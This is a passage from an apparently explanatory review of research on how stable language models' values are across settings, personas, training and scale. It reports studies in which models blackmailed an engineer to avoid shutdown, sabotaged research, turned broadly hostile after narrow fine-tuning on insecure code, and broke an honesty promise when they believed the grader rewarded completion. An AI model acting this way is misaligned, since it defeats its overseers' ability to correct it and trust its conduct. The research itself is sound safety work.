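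Averaging each model's choices over all the sets and both orders produced consistent rankings for four of the five models, and these rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. To see how this can happen, suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 95% of the time when *x* comes first and 35% of the time when *x* comes second. The average is 65%, which looks like a mild preference for *x*, although the model favours *y* when *x* comes second.

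Mazeika et al. average over the order of the options in the same way. Their results are good evidence that capable models have coherent average preferences, but much weaker evidence that a model will follow those preferences when asked a question once.

### The same choices in different settings

People usually consult a model as part of some larger task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 50. They presented each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason briefly before each one.

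The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. The average correlation between the rankings from two settings was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. For example, saving a life ranked above receiving money in every setting, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom. Within that broad order, about 61% of outcomes still changed rank by a statistically reliable amount between at least two settings.

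The implied exchange rates changed even more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of almost 1.9. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other settings.

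Random variation and wording don't explain these differences. In a similar experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, in pairs of settings, which countries have better "vibes" or are more democratic. Changing the setting produced reliably different rankings in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the amount of randomness in the model's output.

Asking about the outcomes without a task gave the second most unusual results of the five settings, after the Reddit post. A question without a task also looks more like a test than ordinary work, and a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are therefore limited evidence of how a model behaves for its users.

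In a separate, exploratory experiment, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts across the same five settings, and classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. For each of these eleven traits, Trhlik and his co-authors ranked the nine models within each setting and compared the five rankings using Kendall's W. To calculate it, one adds up each model's five ranks and finds *S*, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With nine models and five settings, *S* is 1,500 if all the rankings are identical, so

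W = *S*/1,500.

A result of 1 means complete agreement, while five random rankings would average about 0.2. The results ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. Even the low results reflect small changes in writing, because the models' scores were close together and typically differed from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points. This experiment measured how models write, so it provides little evidence about their values.

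Roles have a similar effect to settings. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real people in conversations on different topics, then compared the values they expressed afterward. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families kept their characters' values more stable than the LLaMA-2 and Phi families did, but all were less stable than people. Researchers disagree about whether such changes are a fault or a normal result of following context and taking on a persona.

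### Change during a conversation and after more training

Researchers can miss drift if they only ask a model to describe itself. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models took on assigned characters for long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the self-descriptions of models with strongly marked characters shifted by an average of only 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of how strongly the character came through fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on how the researchers wrote the instructions. The models could still describe their assigned characters after they had partly stopped acting like them. For an assigned character, this may just be a return to the model's usual manner. It would be more serious if a model kept describing itself as honest while acting less honestly.

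Further training can reduce one kind of instability and increase another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that received additional reinforcement learning on moral arguments, using rewards it generated itself. On ambiguous moral choices, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before this training and 6.6% afterwards. But the share of cases in which it accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. In 44% of cases, it still sided with whoever was telling the story when it heard each side's account of the same conflict. A developer who measured only the effect of option order would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had become much steadier.

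### Inconsistent and systematic errors

A model that behaves badly may do the same wrong thing every time or something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence, is

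variance/(bias² + variance).

If a model always picks the same wrong option, this share is 0. If all its error comes from scatter, the share is 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The inconsistent share was larger on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers had a larger inconsistent share, although both halves were similarly accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it is already undecided. When instructed to reason more, every model except Sonnet 4 had a slightly smaller inconsistent share.

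Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the inconsistent share fell with model size on easy questions. It tended to rise with size on the hardest questions, though the trend was noisy.

Inconsistent error can fall even as it makes up a larger share of a model's total error. Suppose a small model has 30 units of systematic error and 10 of inconsistent error, a share of 25%. If a larger model has 5 units of each, inconsistent error has halved but its share has doubled to 50%. Hägele and his co-authors found that larger models had lower total error throughout. On the hardest questions, systematic error fell faster with size than inconsistent error did.

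Most of these tasks have a correct answer and don't involve values. The safety questions come closest to testing values, and the inconsistent share grew with the length of reasoning on those too. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time. They expect advanced systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they add that this may not hold if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, because systematic error could then dominate.

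### Whether larger models have steadier values

The studies appear to disagree about size, but they measure different things:

| What the researchers measured | What happened in larger or more capable models |
|---|---|
| Cycles among averaged forced choices (Mazeika and colleagues) | Fewer cycles |
| Rankings of outcomes across writing tasks (Trhlik and colleagues) | More reliable shifts in the most capable of five models |
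| Inconsistent share of errors (Hägele and colleagues) | Smaller on easy questions, level or larger on the hardest |

Other results mostly agree with the first row. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotional language to descriptions of moral situations. This reversed up to 20% of judgments, but more capable models were less susceptible. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that later and larger Qwen models express more tightly clustered values than earlier and smaller ones. The later models also had different training, so size may not be the only cause.

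*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests one way that greater capability could produce stability. When models chose between a gamble and a certain payment, newer generations made much steadier choices and came closer to choosing whichever option had the higher average payoff. A model that calculates this average will give the same answer however someone words the question. Moral choices rarely come with such a formula, so they may not become steadier in the same way.

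On writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reliable changes of rank in 33% of comparisons between settings, while Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had them in only 12%. This result is less of an exception than it looks, because the outcomes moved almost the same distance on average, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's shifts probably passed the statistical test more often because its choices within each setting varied less at random. However, its implied exchange rates changed more, by a factor of about 3.7 for a typical pair, compared with 1.7 for Llama. Greater capability can therefore reduce random variation without making a model's choices the same across settings.

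Research on factual beliefs gives another reason not to assume that stability grows with model size. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to estimate which statements each model believes, rejects or is undecided about. To measure a belief's stability, they took the other statements the model doesn't reject and calculated the share that leave the belief intact when the model considers the statement and the belief together. If a model still believes that Oslo is in Norway alongside 176 of 200 such statements, that belief's stability is 0.88.

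Neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers was consistently related to this score. The subject mattered more, with typical scores of 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Two other studies of facts suggest that answers can become more consistent as models grow while internal representations do not become more stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models answered paraphrased questions more consistently. In *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026), Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 78% to 81% between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, while a score for the stability of its internal representations fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

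Dies and her co-authors also warn against treating stability as a goal in itself, since a false belief that survives all counterevidence is perfectly stable. The same applies to values. A model that never changed its moral judgments would pass every consistency test, but it would also fail to revise them when new facts warranted it.

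## Whether following context makes values unstable

The strongest argument that developers can't stabilise a model's values without making it less capable is that its values and its capability both depend on how it uses context. To respond well, a model has to infer from the text it is given what kind of document this is, what the task is and who is speaking. The text can also suggest a persona, a consistent character with its own manner and values. If the model adopts that persona, the inference that makes it useful also changes its values.

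*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the theory behind this argument. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A person using a chatbot is therefore talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. The argument for inseparability adds that the other characters remain available, so a conversation may develop in a way that fits one of them better than it fits the Assistant.

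### How small clues add up

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how this could happen gradually. Take a harmless example. A model usually writes in a formal persona but could also write in a playful one, and at the start of a conversation the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of formal. The user jokes a lot, and each passage of the conversation is 1.5 times likelier in a text with a playful assistant than in one with a formal assistant. After *n* passages,

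odds of playful to formal = (1/99) × 1.5ⁿ.

| Passages | Probability of the playful persona |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 8 | 21% |
| 11 | 47% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 20 | 97% |

The playful persona becomes more likely than the other after 12 passages, although each passage is only weak evidence. If the starting odds against it had been a million to one, about 10,000 times stronger, the switch would still have come after 35 passages. Only a persona with a starting probability of exactly zero could never take over. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly proves, within its framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that grows with the length of the prompt.

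Models learn tasks from context in a similar way. If a prompt contains "cat → chat" and "dog → chien", translation into French becomes the most likely task, and a few more examples make it nearly certain. Developers can't simply stop a model from updating on its context, because it then couldn't learn tasks this way.

The calculation assumes that each passage is independent evidence, just as LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent. Twelve jokes from one user may all reflect the single fact that this user likes jokes, in which case the last eleven add little evidence. Jokes in the user's messages are also mainly evidence about the user, and only indirectly about how the assistant should behave. A model that distinguishes these two kinds of evidence would update its estimate of how the assistant should behave much more slowly.

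### Whether values have to follow the tone

The argument needs a further premise, that learning tasks from context requires values to follow context too. To see what this adds, suppose the user of the joking conversation asks whether a bad business plan is sound. The chance of a candid answer is

P(candid) = P(formal) × P(candid if formal) + P(playful) × P(candid if playful).

If the formal persona is candid 98% of the time and the playful one only 60%, the chance of a candid answer falls from about 98% at the start to 76% after 12 passages and 61% after 20. If both personas are candid 98% of the time, the chance stays at 98%, even though the tone changes completely. The model makes the same inference about tone in both cases, but its honesty changes only in the first because there it has learned to associate playfulness with flattery.

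Following context does not necessarily make a model's values unstable. A model can use context to infer what the user wants and which tone suits the conversation, while every persona it is likely to adopt has the same values. Similarly, a novelist has to understand a murderer's motives to write convincing dialogue, but doesn't have to share them.

A weaker premise could still hold in practice. Training text contains many links between manner and values, and a model that predicts the text well will learn them. Post-training would then have to break those links in every setting where they matter. The experiment by Trhlik and colleagues suggests that the links are partly broken, since changing the writing task hardly affected the models' broad ranking of outcomes but did affect how they traded one outcome against another.

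### Larger models and misleading context

If following context were a single ability, a model that became better at it should also become easier to mislead. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues tested a simple form of this in *Better and Worse with Scale* (April 2026). They gave base models factual prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", preceded by a false claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich"), a related truth ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris"), an irrelevant truth ("The water is warm") or a random word ("Calculator") as a distraction.

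They then measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a token merely because it has already appeared in the context. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The entrainment of a token *t* is

Δ = logit of *t* with the context − logit of *t* without it.

Across seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, Δ followed a power law, *a* × *N*ᵇ, where *N* is the number of parameters. A negative exponent *b* means larger models are harder to distract.

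| Context | Exponent *b* | Effect of doubling the model's size on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | −0.33 | Falls by 20% |
| Related truth | −0.135 | Falls by 9% |
| Irrelevant truth | +0.091 | Rises by 7% |
| Random word | +0.217 | Rises by 16% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Since probabilities depend on logits exponentially, the false claim multiplied the odds of "Munich", relative to a token whose logit didn't change, by about 16,000 in the smallest model and by 10 in the largest. For the random word, the factor rose from about 2 to about 7. Each of the four exponents had the same sign in a second family of models, Pythia.

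Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from their context and at suppressing content that conflicts with what they have learned. In their explanation, a false claim triggers both tendencies, but suppression is stronger. A random word makes no claim that could conflict with what the model has learned, so it triggers only copying. The researchers didn't look inside the models to confirm this. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that sensitivity to context is a single quantity that rises with capability.

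The study measured single factual words in base models from 2023, so it provides no direct evidence about values or assistants. If the pattern extends to values, larger models should be better at rejecting an openly bad argument and worse at ignoring incidental features of a prompt. That would fit the finding that the order of two options can change a capable model's moral ranking.

### Steering a model's internal state

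Developers can also steer a model directly instead of relying on it to draw the right inference. Each layer of a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Steering adds a fixed list, the steering vector, to those numbers while the model is running, to push it towards some behaviour. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) worked out the benefits and drawbacks of this method in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

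They score alignment as *B*, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which runs from −1 to +1. Helpfulness is *P*, the probability of the correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the behaviour. With *B*₀ and *P*₀ as the values before steering and *r* as the strength of the vector, their two theorems are

*B* ≥ tanh(*a·r* + arctanh *B*₀)

*P* ≤ *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) · *c* · (1 + *k*²*r*²/2)).

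- tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1, and arctanh is its inverse.
- *a* measures how cleanly the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers and how strongly it reaches the last layer.
- *k* measures how much the vector disturbs the scores of unrelated answers.
- *c* is at most 1. When it equals 1, the second bound matches the model's actual helpfulness at zero steering.

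The first theorem assumes that the vector separates the two kinds of answer in the last layer. The second assumes that, for unrelated questions, the vector pushes the scores of right and wrong answers in random directions. The second theorem holds with probability 1 − 2/*T*, where *T* is the number of likely next tokens, so with ten such tokens the probability is 80%.

When the steering strength *r* is small, the alignment bound rises in proportion to *r* and the helpfulness bound falls in proportion to *r*², so halving *r* halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. The gain is linear because every unit of steering pushes in the useful direction, while the loss is quadratic because random pushes nearly cancel out when they are small. If steering raises one wrong answer's score by *x* relative to the right answer and lowers another's by *x*, their combined weight is multiplied by (eˣ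 + e⁻ˣ)/2, which is 1.005 when *x* is 0.1 but 1.54 when *x* is 1.

The table shows this calculation for a model that starts with 25% aligned answers (*B*₀ = −0.5) and 60% correct answers, with *a* = *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. These values of *a* and *k* are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues obtained by fitting their formulas to real models.

| Strength *r* | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
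|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 59% |
| 1 | 48% | 57% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 33% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 14% |

The first half unit of steering raises alignment by 10 points and lowers the ceiling on correct answers by less than 1 point. Increasing steering from 4 to 8 units raises alignment by 5 points and lowers the ceiling by 19. A developer can therefore make a modest correction with little effect on the ceiling, but relying on steering alone for near-certainty lowers it substantially.

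The second theorem gives only an upper bound, so it can't guarantee that weak steering does little harm to capability; the evidence for that comes from experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, steered the chat version towards them, and tested both on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as international law and medical genetics. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse each behaviour, while the loss of correct answers was still moderate. Performance on a programming test also peaked near zero steering and fell along a similar curve.

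These results support the claim that changing a model's values makes it less helpful, but only for one method, because the theorems derive the loss by assuming that the push is random with respect to everything else the model does. Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which changes the network in many small steps, need not create this noise and so has an advantage in preserving helpfulness. The theorems also qualify the 2023 limit on alignment, which applies to a model whose internals stay fixed while the prompt grows. Under the first theorem's assumptions, a strong enough push on those internals produces an aligned answer to any prompt.

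### Holding a persona in place

Persona vectors apply steering to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can build one from only a plain-language description of a trait. The software collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the model's internal state over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. In a toy network with only two internal numbers, if the averages are (3, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for frank ones, the flattery vector is (2, 0). Subtracting half of it from a state of (2.5, 1) gives (1.5, 1), which is closer to the frank average and leaves the second number unchanged.

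Developers can also measure how far a model's state has moved along the vector during a conversation or after further training. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, found that suppressing a trait while the model was answering could lower its score on the MMLU exam. Applying the vector during fine-tuning, so that training shifted the model less toward the trait, preserved the score much better. How much capability the model lost thus depended on when they intervened as well as on which trait they suppressed.

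*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal state that tracks how closely the model is keeping to its usual Assistant persona. Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from that persona. The Bayesian argument predicts this kind of drift. The researchers call the model's position along the axis "somewhat fragile".

They then tried to hold it in place by activation capping, which leaves the model's state alone while its position on the axis is within the normal range and pushes it back when it moves outside. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, capping cut the share of harmful responses from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama 3.3 70B. Scores on tests of instruction following, mathematics, general knowledge and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Qwen3's score on school mathematics problems went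 from 81% to 83%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Wolf and colleagues' analysis suggests why the cap reduced general ability so little. A constant push disturbs the answer to every question, but a cap has no effect during an ordinary mathematics problem, when the model is already in its usual state. The experiment is evidence against the idea that making a persona steadier must weaken general ability. Much of the problem remains, however, since at least a third of the responses were still harmful.

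### Teaching reasons instead of reactions

Developers can instead change what the model infers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the model worked as an agent inside a company, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper concluded that the safety training hadn't taught the model how to behave as an agent because most of it consisted of ordinary chats. The model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to fall back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in such a story would behave.

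In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This bears directly on the persona argument because the prompts differed only in their evidence about which character was acting. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so departing from the trained character explains only part of the problem.

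The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and averaged its misbehaviour over three tests, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
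| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data is the most informative because it looks least like the tests. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet it achieved the same result as the largest set of temptations with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall behaviour in a separate automated audit. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

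In other experiments, they trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In terms of the formula for the business plan, the stories make more of the model's possible personas behave well, so switching between them does less harm. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments designed to teach harmlessness.

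These measurements cover behaviour and knowledge of the constitution, not skills such as coding or mathematics, so they can't rule out that the training weakened those skills. Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and its models have continued to improve on general tests. Any loss must have been smaller than the gains from other changes, but measuring it would require comparing the same model with and without the training.

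In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures while preserving general capability. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved capability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, which gave the agents a score to improve, but there is no such score for unstable values in a setting that nobody has thought to test.

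### When narrow training changes the persona

A small amount of training can also generalise broadly in harmful ways. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of open questions, and the original model never did.

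In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour didn't appear, so the code alone was not the cause. A malicious character is much more likely than a helpful one to secretly sabotage someone's program, but a helpful character would supply a flawed example for a class. Training seems to have shifted the model towards the character that best explained the examples.

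This is strong evidence that capability and value instability share a mechanism. The same generalisation let Kutasov and colleagues improve an agent's conduct with chats about other people's dilemmas. But sharing a mechanism doesn't make the harm unavoidable, since a few words of explanation prevented it in the control experiment and the model still learned to write the code it was asked for. Developers do have to anticipate what each set of examples implies about the character who would produce it, which is difficult in practice.

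### Values that depend on the grader

Reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on circumstances in a different way. During training, a grader, usually an automated process, rewards the model based on its output. The model may learn to do the task well or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

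*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs about its grader drive its behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's swapped these preferences. If the copies then differ in the direction their graders reward, beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and respond to what it thinks the tester wants.

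They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
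|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on a belief that has no bearing on whether to keep a promise. That fits the definition of value instability, but the model may be pursuing a steadier aim. A model that consistently seeks reward will appear to change its values whenever its belief about what earns reward changes. Repeating the same question wouldn't reveal this, because the model would give the same answer until that belief changed.

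A general increase in suggestibility doesn't explain the trend. Across 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between pairs of other authorities, with no grader involved, and the effect of the documents stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the run. Only the grader's influence clearly grew, and its strength varied from test to test. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

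This is the best evidence for a training claim about values, since the training meant to make o3 more capable also made its honesty more conditional. It doesn't establish the strict claim, because the versions had received no safety training, the beliefs were artificial, and the results come from one company's training run, so another method might produce something different. The usual remedy, adding more varied tasks, may not work. A model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well on all the tasks, so training won't penalise the strategy.

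The result also limits what one can conclude from *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their improvements survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, not the capability training in which reward-seeking grew. They say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. A reward-seeking model could also do well on a behavioural test by guessing what the evaluators want to see.

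*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a note from inside Anthropic, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training on situations close to a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Their advice data generalised much better, though they tested this on a finite set of audits.

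Poor generalisation leaves values dependent on context, but it may come from gaps in training rather than from capability itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety in the training data helped. When they added descriptions of software tools to harmlessness exercises, the model improved faster on the agent tests, although it never needed the tools. They also warn that developers are rapidly expanding the range of environments used for capability training, and that standard safety data may carry over to these environments less well than it once did.

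## Whether robustness rises or falls with scale and training

A model is robust if it performs equally well when someone rewords, perturbs or repeats its input. Hallucination and value instability are partly failures of robustness, since a model that invents a birthday often gives a different one when asked again, and a model with unstable values may reverse its verdict when two options swap places. If robustness had to fall as capability rose, there would be a much stronger argument that these faults are inseparable from capability. Researchers debated whether this trade-off is unavoidable in image classifiers before they debated it in language models.

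### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after changes too small for a person to notice. Developers can counter this with adversarial training, which finds the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the network to label the altered image correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that this loss may be unavoidable and constructed a simple task in which it is.

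Each input in the task has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is very small. If *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on that average.

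An attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, because turning +1 into −1 takes a change of 2.

The conflict affects every possible classifier. Let *a* be a classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature is right, and *b* its error rate on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

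error without attack = 0.95*a* + 0.05*b*

accuracy under attack ≤ 0.95*b* + 0.05*a*.

The second line holds because the attack makes an input with label +1 and strong feature +1 look exactly like an ordinary input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mislabels a fraction *b* of those ordinary inputs as +1, so it labels only the same fraction of the attacked inputs correctly. If its error on ordinary inputs is 1%, *b* is at most 20% and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

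| Accuracy without attack | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the values in the last row. More training data can't improve on these limits, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the classifier learned.

### Real images are further apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) accepted the theorem but doubted that real images resemble the task. In the task, the bell curves of the two classes overlap, so an input from one class can lie very close to an input from the other. The researchers measured the distances between images from different classes in four standard datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

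| Dataset | Size of a typical attack | Smallest distance between classes in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two datasets, they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images. In all four, the distance between classes is more than twice the size of the attack, so a perfect classifier can exist. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, and the classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An attack smaller than *r* leaves an image less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the label doesn't change.

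Building this classifier would require every image that belongs to each class, which no training set contains. The networks Yang and colleagues trained still showed the conflict between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while the most robust method gave 84.5% and 48.6%. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it generalises better. On SVHN, this raised one robust method's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack, though ordinary training with dropout still reached 96.7% on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict comes from current training methods and isn't inherent.

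A later theorem weakens that conclusion. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that a robust classifier may exist without any practical way to learn it. The proof uses a family of tasks in which one fragile feature always gives the label, so a simple algorithm reaches 100% ordinary accuracy. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for each task, but it has to use an arbitrary function of the other features. With 30 two-valued features there are about a billion combinations, and knowing the labels for some of them doesn't help predict the rest. A learner can only become robust by memorising these labels, just as it can only memorise birthdays in the statistical argument about hallucination.

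All three theorems are correct, but they reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the data. A proved trade-off applies to a real system only as far as the system's data resemble the data in the proof. None of the three carries over directly to language, where adding "not" to a question may reverse the right answer, while rewriting every word may leave it the same. Researchers have therefore had to measure how robustness and capability change together in language models.

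### What alignment costs small and large models

The alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when developers train it to behave as they intend. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for it in seven Anthropic models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They began each task with a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful and honest assistant. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the prompt lowered the small models' scores but made little difference to the large models' scores. Askell and colleagues suspect that it confused the small models. The prompt also improved behaviour more in larger models.

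A prompt is a mild intervention, and the researchers expected it to have serious limits, partly because it might teach a model only to imitate a humble expert. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the model itself. After this training, their small models again did worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt and did about as well as before on tests with them.

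Reasoning models complicated this pattern. In 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason at length and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at mathematics and science problems, a loss the researchers called the "safety tax". The loss was much larger when the training examples were short, immediate refusals than when they included reasoning about the request. Training on immediate refusals also teaches a model to answer without reasoning first, so some of the loss may come from that rather than from the safer behaviour.

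Some newer methods reduce ability less. Activation capping and the training methods that Claude-based agents devised, both described earlier, reduced bad behaviour with little loss of ability. The size of the loss therefore depends on the method and, for at least some methods, on the size of the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good behaviour reduces ability by a fixed amount, although no experiment has shown that the loss is always zero.

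### Correlating safety with general capability

If good behaviour generally reduced capability, more capable models should score lower on safety tests. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared capability and safety scores across dozens of models. Their concern was safetywashing, their term for developers presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They first collected each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then combined these into one weighted score chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Finally, they ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The usual formula for this agreement, when no two models tie, is

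ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *D* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

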